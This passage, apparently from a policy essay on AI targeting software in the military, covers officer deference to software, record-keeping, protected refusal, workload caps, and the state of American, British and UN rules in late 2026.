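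Practice without AI is a remedy for lost skill. Airline pilots are the closest comparison. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still control the plane by hand, even if they seldom practiced. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. If officers are similar, they should occasionally train with the software turned off and work out for themselves what a building is and whether to attack it. Going through the software's steps on paper would preserve the less important skill. These exercises take staff away from other work, and an army at war may feel it cannot spare them.

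Records can show where people defer to the software, and make it harder for a senior officer to blame a junior one. A useful record would include what the software recommended, what the officer opened, how long they looked at it, and who set the time limit. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) also calls for reports after operations on where AI choices worked or failed, and for independent boards to investigate every failure involving AI. But officers may be less willing to hesitate if they know the army is recording it, unless the army also protects those who do.

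Protected refusal is for people who doubt the machine but fear the consequences of saying so. Besides barring punishment for honest refusals, an army could let officers report pressure to someone outside their chain of command. Civil aviation offers a partial model. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system can usually avoid a penalty, and investigators learn about dangers that have not yet killed anyone. Armies will worry, sometimes rightly, that officers will use this protection to avoid hard decisions.

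Workload limits make the other measures possible. An army could cap the number of targets an officer may approve in a shift and require a second officer for any beyond that. The right cap is unknown, but planted errors could help find it by showing how many targets an officer can review before catching fewer of the errors. A cap will also tempt people to bundle many targets into one approval, a practice Hill and Gerras feared.

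### The rules in late 2026

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force. The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the research on the aircraft experiments and was then a Pentagon official, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive instead sets requirements for testing, review and use.

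The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so a program that only proposes targets falls outside it. A weapon's category can also depend on the instructions given to its operator. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons able to act fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of policy. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system.

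On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. One aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask what would offset the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgment. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised directive appears to have become public by early December.

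The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill, completed on June 10, would require ways for operators to supervise and stop a system, enough data for them to monitor it, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a record of failures and near misses, and would forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. But it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, interprets the proposals in Congress as requiring some governance of decision-support systems too.

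If the record-keeping requirements are enacted, they would give investigators much of the information they have lacked. Testing would be the weak point, because the Pentagon's budget request proposed a two-thirds cut to the office that would do the testing, the Arms Control Association reports.

Suppliers can also limit how the military uses their models. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon, which wanted vendors to accept "any lawful use", responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions". But a safeguard against use in fully autonomous weapons would not stop officers from deferring to the same model's advice.

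Britain's defense ministry stated in 2022 that it would not accept weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human involvement suited to the context. It did not rule out AI in weapons. Its policy and the more detailed directive it issued in 2024 apply to AI across defense, so they cover planning and targeting software. But that condition leaves commanders about as much discretion as the word "appropriate" does in the American directive.

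At the United Nations, governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a treaty on conventional weapons. They gave an expert group until the end of 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. The talks work by consensus, so one state can block a result. They concern systems that engage targets without further human intervention, which Maven does not do. In December 2024, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a nonbinding resolution calling for further consultations on such weapons. It also passed a nonbinding resolution that month on military AI more broadly.

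The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain have a wider scope that includes decision support. The second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a nonbinding "Blueprint for Action" that about 60 countries endorsed but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

| Rule or process | Force | Autonomous weapons | Software that only advises |
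|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the Pentagon | Covered | Not covered |
| Senate committee draft | None unless enacted | Covered | Covered, on Clark's reading |
| British defense AI policy | Binding within the ministry | Covered | Covered in general terms |
| UN expert talks | None without an agreement | Covered | Not covered |
| Military AI summits | Voluntary | Covered | Covered in general terms |
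| Law of armed conflict | Binding | Covered | Covered through the duty to verify targets |

The strictest rule on advisory software is the old duty to verify targets, which does not mention AI. The newer rules could add a great deal by defining what verification requires of someone working at a screen, such as how recent an image must be, but most use only general terms.

### Enemies, errors and empty approvals

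Human checks take time, and an enemy may not slow down to allow for them. This is a strong objection to requiring human approval before firing at incoming missiles, but a weak one to checking a fixed building before a war that the attacker has chosen to start. Many cases fall in between. For example, a mobile launcher may drive away while an officer waits for a second image, so the army has to decide how many launchers it will let escape to avoid killing one family.

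Human review can also add errors, as in the earlier example of the reviewer who blocked more good strikes than bad ones. It can miss errors too. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, a former Army Ranger, describes one such failure in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

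Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions, but still wants a human to make the decision in close combat. The story supports the first point better than the second, since a human did make the decision. It also shows that several checks offer little protection when they all lead people to the same mistake. Requiring a second signature would have helped less than adding a source that could have revealed the mistake, such as a reliable map of each friendly platoon's position.

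A required approval can become a formality too. Officers who only have to sign can do so without looking, and those who have to keep the image open for two minutes can look at something else. Planted errors are harder to get around, because an officer has to find them. But in a real operation the army must make certain that nobody ever attacks a planted target, so most of this testing belongs in exercises.

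### Rejecting machine command altogether

Some states may decide that machines should never direct their soldiers, even if letting them do so would win more battles. Sparrow and Henschke's explanation of why minotaur teams will spread suggests what such a state would have to do.

Sparrow and Henschke suggest that keeping humans in command would require better robots, so that soldiers became as easy to replace as officers. They warn that the software in such robots might also be better at command, so the state would have to make sure the robots took orders from human officers.

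The state would also have to keep officers who can command without AI. That would mean the army letting them command real operations while they were still learning, sometimes when software would have done better, and explaining that choice to the families of soldiers who died as a result.

Finally, it would need some assurance that its rivals had not handed decisions to AI. This may be the hardest task. Van Diggelen and colleagues observe that human control is far harder to detect than an illegal chemical. An inspector can test a shell for nerve agent, but a headquarters could direct its software in the morning and follow it by the afternoon, with the same officers at the same screens. To prove which was happening, an inspector would need the army's own records of how its officers make decisions, and few armies would show those to an enemy.
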